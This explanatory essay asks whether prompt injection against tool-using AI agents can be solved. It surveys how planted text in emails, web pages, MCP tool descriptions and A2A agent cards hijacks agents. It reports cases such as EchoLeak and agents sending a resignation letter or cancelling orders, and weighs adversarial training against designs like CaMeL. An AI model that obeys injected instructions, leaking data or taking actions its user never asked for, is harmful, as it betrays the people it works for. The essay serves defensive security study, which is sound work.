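# Can prompt injection in tool-using AI agents be solved?

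## What prompt injection is and what it would mean to solve it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that works by continuing the text it receives. The attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, web page or shared document, and the model follows them instead of doing what its user or developer asked. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools. An agent can search an inbox, open a web page or query a database, and often it can also send, buy and delete things. Planted text that would make a chatbot give a bad answer may therefore make an agent lose the user's money or private files before the user notices.

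### From a stranger's email to a harmful action

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the key points of their unread messages. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an address the stranger controls. This example is from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the security of the company's browser agent.

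The model can reach the inbox only by writing a tool call, which is a request that ordinary software outside the model carries out. Here it first writes a call to fetch the unread mail, and the software adds the text of those messages to the model's input. The model then continues from all of that input, including the user's request and the stranger's passage. Usually it writes the summary. If the attack works, it writes a call to find the tax documents and another to send them. The software runs both because they have the right form and come from an assistant logged in with the user's own permissions. The result is exfiltration, the transfer of private data to someone who should not have it, and it happens without a stolen password or a software malfunction.

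OpenAI also produced a working attack of this sort against its own agent. Its automated attacker, a model trained to look for such weaknesses, placed an email in a test user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, followed its instructions and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user's request was unrelated to the attack, which shows that a planted message can sit in an inbox until some ordinary task leads the agent to read it.

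### Why the model follows the stranger

An office worker can tell a manager's order from a stranger's letter partly because they arrive by different routes, but a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, a stranger's email and its own earlier output as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). It works by predicting the next token from the ones before. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it. The recruiter meant the CV as data and the scoring request as an instruction, but inside the model, the post says, "there is only ever 'next token'".

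Developers try to mark the difference with tags that give the role of each stretch of text (user, tool output, the model's own reasoning and so on), and they train the model to give tool output no authority. But the tags are more tokens in the same sequence. The model learns to follow them in training, and no separate mechanism enforces them.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strong the habit is. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights are public. With the correct tags in place, the classifier gave the model's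 reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with the tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as the user's words. The result depended on what the text sounded like, and the tags hardly affected it. Text in the style of a user's request that arrived as tool output, as in the email example, also registered mostly as the user's.

Attacks succeed more often when this confusion is greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent exfiltrate data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. That correlation could have another cause, but in a related attack they reworded the planted text to keep its argument and remove its imitative style, and success fell from 61% to 10%. This is good evidence that the style accounts for much of the attack's success.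 However, the six models they attacked all date from 2025, so the evidence is about models as companies train them now. It does not prove that no training method could make a model keep track of where text came from.

### How it differs from a jailbreak

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces how the attack developed afterwards. In early cases, called direct prompt injection, the user typed the malicious text. In 2023 researchers began using indirect prompt injection, which plants instructions in outside content that an application will fetch. The user is then the victim rather than the attacker, and a single page containing such instructions can reach every user whose assistant opens it.

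Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get round the model's own rules, for instance to obtain advice the model should refuse to give. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His test for prompt injection, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, is whether an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text.

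The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injections matters because they call for different defences. A jailbreak asks for something the model should not do for anyone, whereas a prompt injection can ask for something that would be fine if the user had requested it, such as having an email assistant forward tax documents. Training a model to refuse harmful requests gives little protection against such an injection, since the request is harmful only because of its source. Brodt and colleagues note that injected text may not need a jailbreak when it asks only for things the model routinely does. An attacker who wants more can combine the two by planting a jailbreak in a web page.

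### What MCP and A2A add

Two open standards have made it far easier to connect agents to the outside world. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that now hosts both standards. The operator of a calendar, database or payment service runs an MCP server, and any agent that supports the protocol can use the service without custom code. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times the level at the start of the year, and more than 950 servers in the directory for Anthropic's assistant.

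A model needs to know what each tool does to choose among them, so the server supplies descriptions in ordinary language, which go into the model's sequence of tokens with everything else. Whoever runs the server can therefore put text in front of the model. *Jumping the line* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that an injection in a tool description takes effect before the agent uses the tool, so asking the user to approve each use comes too late to stop it. The Model Context Protocol specification says that developers should distrust tool descriptions unless they trust the server, and that applications must get the user's consent before invoking any tool. The specification acknowledges that the protocol itself cannot enforce these principles.

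The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Google launched it in April 2025, and it reached its first stable version in March 2026, backed by more than 150 organisations, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it, so that other agents can send it tasks. Huawei, for example, uses A2A to let its phone assistant pass tasks to agents inside apps.

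Here too, someone else wrote the incoming text. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), warns that the descriptions in a card can carry injected instructions into the model that reads them. Version 1.0 supports digital signatures on cards, which let a developer check that nobody has altered a card since its owner signed it, but not whether the owner is trustworthy. The developers of the A2A project's sample code advise treating an outside agent's messages and results as untrusted data as well, meaning content that an attacker could have written or altered.

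The weakness lies in the model, and neither standard created it. But every new connection gives the agent another source of text, and most also let it take another kind of action. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the turning point at the agent's ability to send mail, write files or spend money, because a sentence on a web page can then have effects in the world. Connections also compound the risk, because an agent with ten servers attached reads text from ten parties, and text from any one of them may steer the tools that the other nine provide.

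### Evidence that the threat is real

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that a single outside email containing hidden instructions could make it leak internal data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), named after the researchers' label for the flaw, reconstructs the case. The employee did not need to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, it would retrieve the email along with internal documents. The hidden instructions would then lead it to write confidential details into its answer, in a form that made the employee's own application send them to an outside server.

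Microsoft had a detector for injected instructions, a filter on links in Copilot's answers, and a limit on the sites from which the application could load content, but the attack got past all three. Copilot could not send email by itself. The data got out when the application displayed an answer, which few people would have listed among the assistant's capabilities.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, the details came out on 11 June, and the company reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. That word is strong, since only researchers seem to have carried out the attack. The case shows that a widely used product was vulnerable despite layered defences, but not how often criminals attempt such attacks.

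Google studied that question in *AI threats in the wild* (2026). Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month, for well-known injection phrases. They then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether the suspicious text fit its context, and checked the results by hand. This filtering was essential because most of the raw matches were harmless, and many of those were articles and papers about prompt injection.

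Much of what remained was fairly harmless. Some site owners had planted pranks, such as telling the assistant to change its tone, and some had asked it to include extra context in summaries. Others wanted assistants to promote their business or stay off the site. A small number of injections were meant to steal data or delete the reader's files, and these mostly looked like experiments by individuals. Google saw little sign of the advanced techniques security researchers had already published, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

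Google published that percentage increase without the number of pages behind it, and the trend covers only three months. The archive omits private email, which was the route into Copilot, along with most social media and anything else behind a login. A search for known phrases will also miss a carefully worded attack. And Google counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. Still, the increase is consistent with later news. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

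### Three meanings of "solved"

People who ask whether prompt injection can be solved may have any of three things in mind:

1. The model never obeys injected text.
2. The system guarantees that injected text cannot cause certain specified harms.
3. The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all defences are in place, is low enough for a given use.

A model that never obeys injected text would be the most complete solution but the hardest to verify, because no test can cover every text an attacker might write. It is also hard to say what the model should ignore. OpenAI advises users against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which ask the agent to act on what other people's messages tell it to do. The site owners who wanted extra context in summaries were also giving instructions, and many users would be glad to have those followed. So besides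 separating instructions from data, the model has to work out which instructions its user would want it to follow.

A guarantee here means a property that ordinary software enforces whatever the model outputs. In the email example, the software could refuse to send anything to an address that the user had not supplied. Even if the stranger's passage then fooled the model completely, the software would not email the tax documents to the stranger. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that careful design may produce systems that stay secure "even if the underlying language model itself is vulnerable". But a guarantee covers only the property specified. A rule about recipients does not stop the stranger from corrupting the summary, and a rule about outgoing email would not have stopped EchoLeak, where the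 data left by another route.

Whether the residual risk is low enough depends on the use as much as on the defence. An attack that succeeds once in a hundred tries may be tolerable in an assistant that summarises public news but not in one that pays invoices. An attacker can also keep trying. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a real attacker can do better by learning from the failures. David C concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise treats prompt injection as a problem that nobody will "solve" once and for all.

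Some of the disagreement in the field shrinks once these meanings are separated. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it was writing about a browser agent that can do nearly anything its user can do in a browser. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer designs with "provable resistance" to prompt injection, but these work by preventing an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they rely on the current class of language models.

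## The view that the risk can be reduced but not removed

OpenAI wrote on 22 December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", in a post announcing that it had just made its browser agent harder to attack. It compared prompt injection with scams and social engineering, in which criminals trick people into handing over money or passwords. Banks and email providers can make fraud rarer and less profitable, though nobody expects them to abolish it. OpenAI similarly hopes that each round of fixes will make a successful attack more difficult and expensive. Its long-term goal is for users to trust the agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", though even such a colleague will occasionally fall for a convincing scam.

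OpenAI wrote that the nature of prompt injection makes guarantees "challenging", but it did not say they are impossible. It included safeguards outside the model among its defences.

Prompt injection differs from scams in ways that help both defenders and attackers. OpenAI can retrain its agent after a new attack and send every user the new version in a single update, which nobody can do for the public after a new fraud. But an attack that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, while people differ in what they fall for.

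### The NCSC's argument from databases

OpenAI gave little argument for its forecast beyond the comparison. David C had offered an argument two weeks earlier, in the NCSC post on prompt injection and SQL injection.

Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form, a visitor can type SQL and get the database to run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately as the value for the blank, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. David C points out that the fixes for other attacks of this family also enforce a separation between instructions and data that the machine already recognises.

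A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data, and David C regards tags and training as attempts to add one.

David C therefore prefers to compare a language model to what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them. For instance, a print service that can read every file on a computer might print a private file for a user who has no right to see it. Engineers can fix this by making the service check the user's rights first. But a language model cannot reliably tell whose request it is acting on, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

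On this view, organisations have to manage a residual risk. They should assume that an attacker who fools the model can use every tool the model can call, and limit the damage with ordinary software. David C cites CaMeL and the design patterns as ways to do this, and OpenAI's design advice of March 2026 was similar. Filters that look for known phrases are a poor substitute, because an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways. David C also warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

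### From "do not" to "never"

This argument draws a conclusion about what will ever be possible from a premise about how language models work now. David C qualifies this conclusion in some places, writing that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever totally mitigate prompt injection, but in others writes without qualification that the risk "can't be mitigated".

The cautious version of this view is easier to defend. SQL injection also looked like a permanent problem while developers kept inserting users' text directly into database commands, and it became rare once better tools and habits spread. Someone might similarly build a language model that marks the origin of every token in a way no text can forge, and that limits how much outside tokens can influence its choice of actions. Today's models only predict the next token, but that does not rule out such a design.

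A better reason for pessimism is that an agent, unlike a database, has to understand outside text and let it affect what it does, because that is often the point of the task. If a colleague writes that a meeting has moved to Thursday, a good assistant changes the calendar. Even if every message were perfectly labelled with its origin, the assistant would know who sent it, but not whether it was true or whether the user would want it acted on. An attacker who could no longer pass off text as the user's own could still send an invoice with a false account number.

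So it is plausible that the risk can never be removed for agents that must act on what strangers tell them. The claim that models will always mistake a stranger's words for their user's is much less well supported, since training is meant to reduce that failure.

### Training the agent against an automated attacker

OpenAI's main method is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the attacks that currently fool it. In the version OpenAI described in December 2025, the attacker is the model that found the resignation-letter attack. It sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent against the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection and tries again, repeating this several times before its final attempt.

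OpenAI trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes. It chose this method because a serious attack may take the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and it is clear only at the end whether the attack worked. OpenAI then trains a new version of the agent on the successful attacks, runs the attacker against that version, and repeats the cycle. It also uses the agent's failures to improve monitoring and other safeguards, and can add techniques it sees real attackers using to the cycle. OpenAI thinks it can stay ahead partly because its attacker can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see.

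OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger successor. GPT-Red trains alongside a varied group of defending models and earns a reward when an attack works. The defenders earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so they gain nothing by refusing to act. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on it as on some of its largest training runs of this kind.

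In a set of scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found a successful attack against the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. This gap suggests that an agent tested only by humans may be far weaker than it looks. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that was running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

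OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One family of attacks, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model of the new series. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability, which matters because a model can become safer just by doing less.

### What the robustness scores measure

OpenAI publishes scores from these tests in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. Each score is the share of GPT-Red's attempts that the model resisted. The two tests cover indirect attacks and direct ones, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The August figures below come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), and the September figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The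 October figures are OpenAI's own, as reported by 鲍 in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

| Model | Date (2026) | Indirect attacks resisted | Direct attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 96.23% | about 99.95% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.79% | 99.99% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October | 97.13% | 99.99% |
| GPT-6 Luna | October | 95.80% | 99.79% |

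All four models do worse on indirect attacks, the kind that matters most for agents. Astra, the largest, fails about one-eighteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The cheaper models, which most ChatGPT users get, have improved less or not at all. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted 97.06% of indirect attacks in August, more than its successor, GPT-6 Luna, did in October. Yet OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Luna was a substantial improvement over its predecessor. The model or the attacks may have changed between the two cards, and small differences between cards mean little.

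Gray Swan, an outside firm that evaluates AI security, also tested Astra against 1,810 attacks selected from contests held earlier in 2026. The attacks covered coding, using a computer and calling other tools. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given harmful goal succeeds against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence because the attacks did not come from GPT-Red, but they predate Astra, so nobody had revised them to beat it.

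Live attackers can make such revisions. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, contestants in a public competition in November 2026 succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and in 11.4% against the easiest. Gray Swan's competitions collect both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so these rates don't measure prompt injection alone.

Anthropic's system cards from earlier in the year show a similar range. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that a single attempt on a Gray Swan benchmark of 19 scenarios succeeded 0.1% of the time against Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that the rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero even with 100 attempts. In a different test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time with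 one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200, according to *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026).

A model's score can also change a great deal with the situation. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where it had planted instructions to do things like disclose private information. In runs where the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorised action 52% of the time, the September version of GPT-6 Sol 11% of the time, and Astra never. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, but 11% is still almost four times the failure rate that GPT-Red's attacks produced in October.

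### Why 97.13% is not a real-world rate

If GPT-6 Sol had a 97.13% chance of resisting each attempt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.9713ⁿ. This is about 50% for 24 attempts and 95% for 100. With Astra's 99.79%, an attacker would need about 330 attempts for a 50% chance of success.

Real attempts are not independent, however. An average of 97.13% could mean that every situation carries a 2.87% risk, or that attacks always work in 2.87% of situations and never in the rest. In the second case, repeating an attack in the same situation would not help the attacker. Real agents seem to fall between these extremes. If attempts against Opus 4.6 had been independent, attackers would have reached a 78.6% success rate after about eight attempts instead of 200.

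A score from one set of attacks also does not carry over to another. Applied to OpenAI's own scores, the formula predicts that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 44% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 3% of the time against Astra. Gray Swan's estimates were 27.0% and 8.5%, so the formula's prediction was too high for the older model and too low for the newer one.

Other differences between the test and everyday use make everyday use safer than the score suggests. GPT-Red is far more skilled than most people who plant text on web pages, and it can observe its target's responses, which a stranger sending an email usually cannot. Products also add safeguards, such as asking the user to confirm a payment, that may prevent harm even when an attack succeeds against the model. But the score may also understate the risk, because OpenAI trained these models to resist GPT-Red in particular,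 and a different attacker may know tricks that GPT-Red never found. Converting any score into a rate of actual harm would also require knowing how often agents encounter attacks, which nobody has measured well.

### More attacks can make worse training

Past defences give some reason to doubt that the failure rate will keep falling until it hardly matters. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that they had beaten 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

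More recently, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a natural assumption about adversarial training, that an attacker which finds more weaknesses will also produce a better-trained defender. The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer 33.39%. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, PISmith yielded 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer 4,282.

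The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both against three new kinds of attack. The strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's smaller collection in 27.5%.

This result compares two trained copies of the model, so it does not show that training made the model weaker. Both copies had evidently improved on the original, since the researchers chose test tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against it. The test was also small, with only 40 tasks. The percentages stand for 19 and 11 of them, and the gap could be partly luck, although Zorz notes that the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups the researchers tried.

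Their explanation is that once an attack tool had found a trick that worked, such as claiming that the user's task was already complete, it kept using that trick. Both tools were rewarded for varying their attacks, but the rewards counted differences in wording, which RL-Hammer could produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A model trained on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick and little else. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* had already noted that automated attackers "often repeat known attack strategies".

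The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an extra reward for using a technique it has not used before. Agents trained this way resisted nearly all off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, and the trained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks than the original model. Attackers who could revise their injections around 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. Varied attacks therefore seem to make training considerably more effective, without making the agent secure against a persistent attacker.

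Supporters of training can reply, with some justification, that the leading companies now use much stronger attackers than PISmith or RL-Hammer. Those tools attacked a model that never changed, so a single trick could keep earning rewards indefinitely. GPT-Red's opponents were learning too, so a trick stopped earning rewards once they had learned to resist it. The defences that Nasr and colleagues beat were also older than GPT-Red. Astra became better at resisting Gray Swan's attacks as well, which suggests that it learned more than how to resist GPT-Red.

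This is a good reason to expect the risk to fall further, but malicious groups could use stronger automated attackers too. GPT-Red succeeded in more than six times as many scenarios as human testers, and although OpenAI keeps it private, a well-funded group could train something like it. OpenAI responds that it has more computing power than outside attackers and a better view of its own models. That advantage is probably large against an ordinary criminal, but it would be smaller against a government or anyone using newer models to attack an agent that its owner has not updated.

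## The view that the system around the model can give guarantees

Even models with the best robustness scores can still be fooled by an attacker who keeps trying. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker will fool the model, and work out what the software around it should allow in that case. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted data, that data must not be able to trigger any action that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent must be unable to call tools that could damage or disclose the user's data. Its written answers must also be limited, because they can leak data, as in the EchoLeak case.

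If the software enforces this principle, a cleverer injection doesn't help the attacker. But useful agents often have to act on what they read, so each of the six design patterns proposed by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues makes the agent somewhat less flexible in exchange for protection.

### The six patterns

The simplest pattern is the action selector, in which the model picks actions from a fixed list and gets no results back. A customer-service bot built this way can send a customer a link to their last order or point them to the password settings, but it never reads a web page or an email.

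In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model without dangerous tools reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as a yes or no on whether the file is an invoice. A later step combines the answers. Instructions hidden in a malicious file can cause that file to be wrongly counted as an invoice, but they cannot make the agent email other files to a stranger.

The context-minimization pattern deals with hostile text in the user's own request. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to give a huge discount, the system turns the request into a database query and deletes the request before the model writes its reply.

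The other three patterns suit assistants that handle mail and files:

- **Plan-then-execute:** The model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. The software then runs those calls and no others, although what the agent reads can still affect the details that go into them.
- **Dual LLM:** A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never sees untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under placeholder names, which the privileged model can use without seeing what they stand for.
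- **Code-then-execute:** The model writes a complete program for the task. The program can call tools, and it can pass untrusted text to a model that has none. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, follows this pattern.

### One request, three designs

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, works through an example from the CaMeL paper. A user writes "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting", and the meeting notes contain both Bob's email address and the name of the document. The agent has to find the notes, extract the name and the address, fetch the document and send it. Suppose an attacker has edited the notes.

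An ordinary agent decides what to do next after reading the notes, so planted text could make it forward the whole inbox. Planted text could not make a plan-then-execute agent do this, because forwarding the inbox is not in its plan. The pattern protects the agent's control flow, meaning which actions it takes and in what order. But the user never gave Bob's address, so the agent has to take it from the notes. If the attacker has put their own address there, the agent will send them the document while still following its plan.

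The dual LLM pattern has the same gap. The privileged model requests Bob's address and receives a placeholder, so the attacker's text never reaches it. But the quarantined model processes that text and may return the attacker's address, which the software then puts into the email. Willison, who proposed the pattern in 2023, writes that he did not know of this flaw until he read the CaMeL paper.

Neither design protects the data flow, meaning which pieces of data go into which actions. Writing the plan as a program does not protect it by itself, but it lets software trace where every value came from.

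### How CaMeL checks the address

CaMeL combines the two models of the dual LLM pattern with this kind of tracing. It handles a request in four steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the user's mail or files. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python, a language that models already write well.
2. Where the program needs something from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
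3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value worked out from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter consults a security policy. This is a short Python function that examines the tool, the data going into it and the labels on that data, and then allows or blocks the call. The system can also ask the user to approve a doubtful one.

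In the example, the label on Bob's address shows that it came from the notes. A policy might allow email only to addresses the user already trusts, so the system sends the document if the notes contain Bob's usual address and asks the user first if they contain an unfamiliar one. Another policy could check whether the recipient is allowed to read the document. The attack can fail even if neither model notices it, though a user tired of such questions might approve the attacker's address anyway.

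Untrusted text still has some influence over what happens. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that a program may take one action if a tool returns a certain value and a different action otherwise, so an attacker who controls the value can choose between them. But the attacker cannot add an action that the program did not already contain.

CaMeL applies its policies one call at a time, so it may detect a violation only partway through a program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts. In the paper's example, a security team requires approval before anyone isolates a computer. If the program has no approval step, the system detects the omission before calling any tool and prompts the model to repair the program.

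### What the protection costs

The standard test for these designs is AgentDojo, which simulates office, Slack, banking and travel tools. It has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 35 attacker goals. An attacker plants text in the tools' results to try to make the agent carry out one of these goals. Researchers count how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

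*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. However, CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, which makes it more expensive to run.

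The size of the loss depends heavily on the policies, although seven percentage points seems modest. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, with its policy checks off and then on. They also tested their own agent, Randori.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 239 of 240 |
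| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 231 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 430 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 357 of 357 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 432 of 432 |

This table covers only 16 different tasks, so small gaps in it mean little. Still, the checks reduced the number of tasks CaMeL completed by almost half and stopped only a few more attacks. The benefit looks small because, according to Garby and colleagues, control-flow protection is enough in 97 of the 144 pairings of a task with an attack. In those pairings, the attack needs a tool call that would never appear in a program for the task. An attacker who knew the checks were off would concentrate on the remaining pairings, for example by changing account numbers, and the checks would then be more useful.

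Two of the five attacks that succeeded with the checks off exploited a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model had written a program with a case for each tool, which could carry out any instruction in the file. This gave control to whoever wrote the file, which the separation of the two models should prevent.

Randori recovers the lost tasks mainly through what Garby and colleagues call endorsement. When the privileged model writes the program, it can mark certain untrusted data, such as the details of a bill the user has asked it to pay, as acceptable for a sensitive action. It does this before the agent reads any untrusted data, so an injection cannot influence the decision. Randori also tests each program in a simulated bank until it works, and only then runs it on the real account.

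Across three models, Randori resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the agent blocks this attack but completes fewer tasks (62.5% instead of 75% with Qwen3.7-plus). Tracking can show that a payment request came from the file, but not whether the request is genuine. The CaMeL paper reports a successful attack of the same kind and treats it as outside the system's scope.

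### What CaMeL leaves unsolved

In a section titled "So, are prompt injections solved now?", the CaMeL paper begins its answer with "No", mainly because users have to write security policies and keep them up to date. Willison praises CaMeL as the first credible defence he has seen that does more than add another layer of AI, but the policies make him nervous. After two decades working on application security, he still finds Amazon's system of access permissions hard to understand. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of defences, left CaMeL out of one group of tests because each set of tasks would have needed its own extensive policies.

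Policies also depend on accurate labels. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so if the user pastes a passage from a stranger's web page, the privileged model processes it as if the user had written it.

CaMeL also does not stop an attacker from corrupting a summary or the body of a permitted email. Narisetty and colleagues note that the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such attacks. That leaves out much of what could go wrong with an assistant whose main job is to write reports that people act on.

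### Tasks that no one can plan in advance

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its program before anyone knows what the untrusted text contains, which is a weakness when a task requires the agent to change its plan along the way. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such a change, so AgentDojo hardly tests this weakness. They built 60 tasks that all require one. For instance, a checkout page might tell the agent to log in first, and the login might require a code that arrives by email.

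Undefended agents completed between 10% and 60% of these tasks, depending on the model. CaMeL completed none with any of the four models. No attack succeeded against it either, but blocking attacks is easy for an agent that completes no tasks. Li and colleagues designed every task to need replanning, so we can't infer from this result how often CaMeL would fail in ordinary use. The result does show that CaMeL can't do tasks of this kind, which include much of what people want from a browser agent.

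The result fits Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with today's models. To show how hard it is to make a model itself robust, they point to image recognition, where more than a decade of research has not stopped deliberately altered images from fooling models.

One response is to drop the fixed plan and accept a weaker guarantee. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) lets the agent choose its steps as it goes and mainly checks where each action is directed. Tools usually return an email's sender or a payment's account number in a dedicated field, whereas injected instructions arrive in free text, such as the body of an email. The software therefore accepts a recipient if the user named it or if a tool returned it in a dedicated field. In tests with three models on all four AgentDojo suites, the benchmark's standard attack never redirected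 an action to the attacker.

The guarantee covers who receives what the agent sends, but not the content, and it assumes that attackers can write only in free text. In Bob's request, the address comes from meeting notes, which are free text, so the software at first refuses it as it would an attacker's. A second language model may then overrule the refusal, so safety for requests like this one again depends partly on a model's judgement. The second model cannot overrule it if the software has already removed the passage containing the address as a likely injection.

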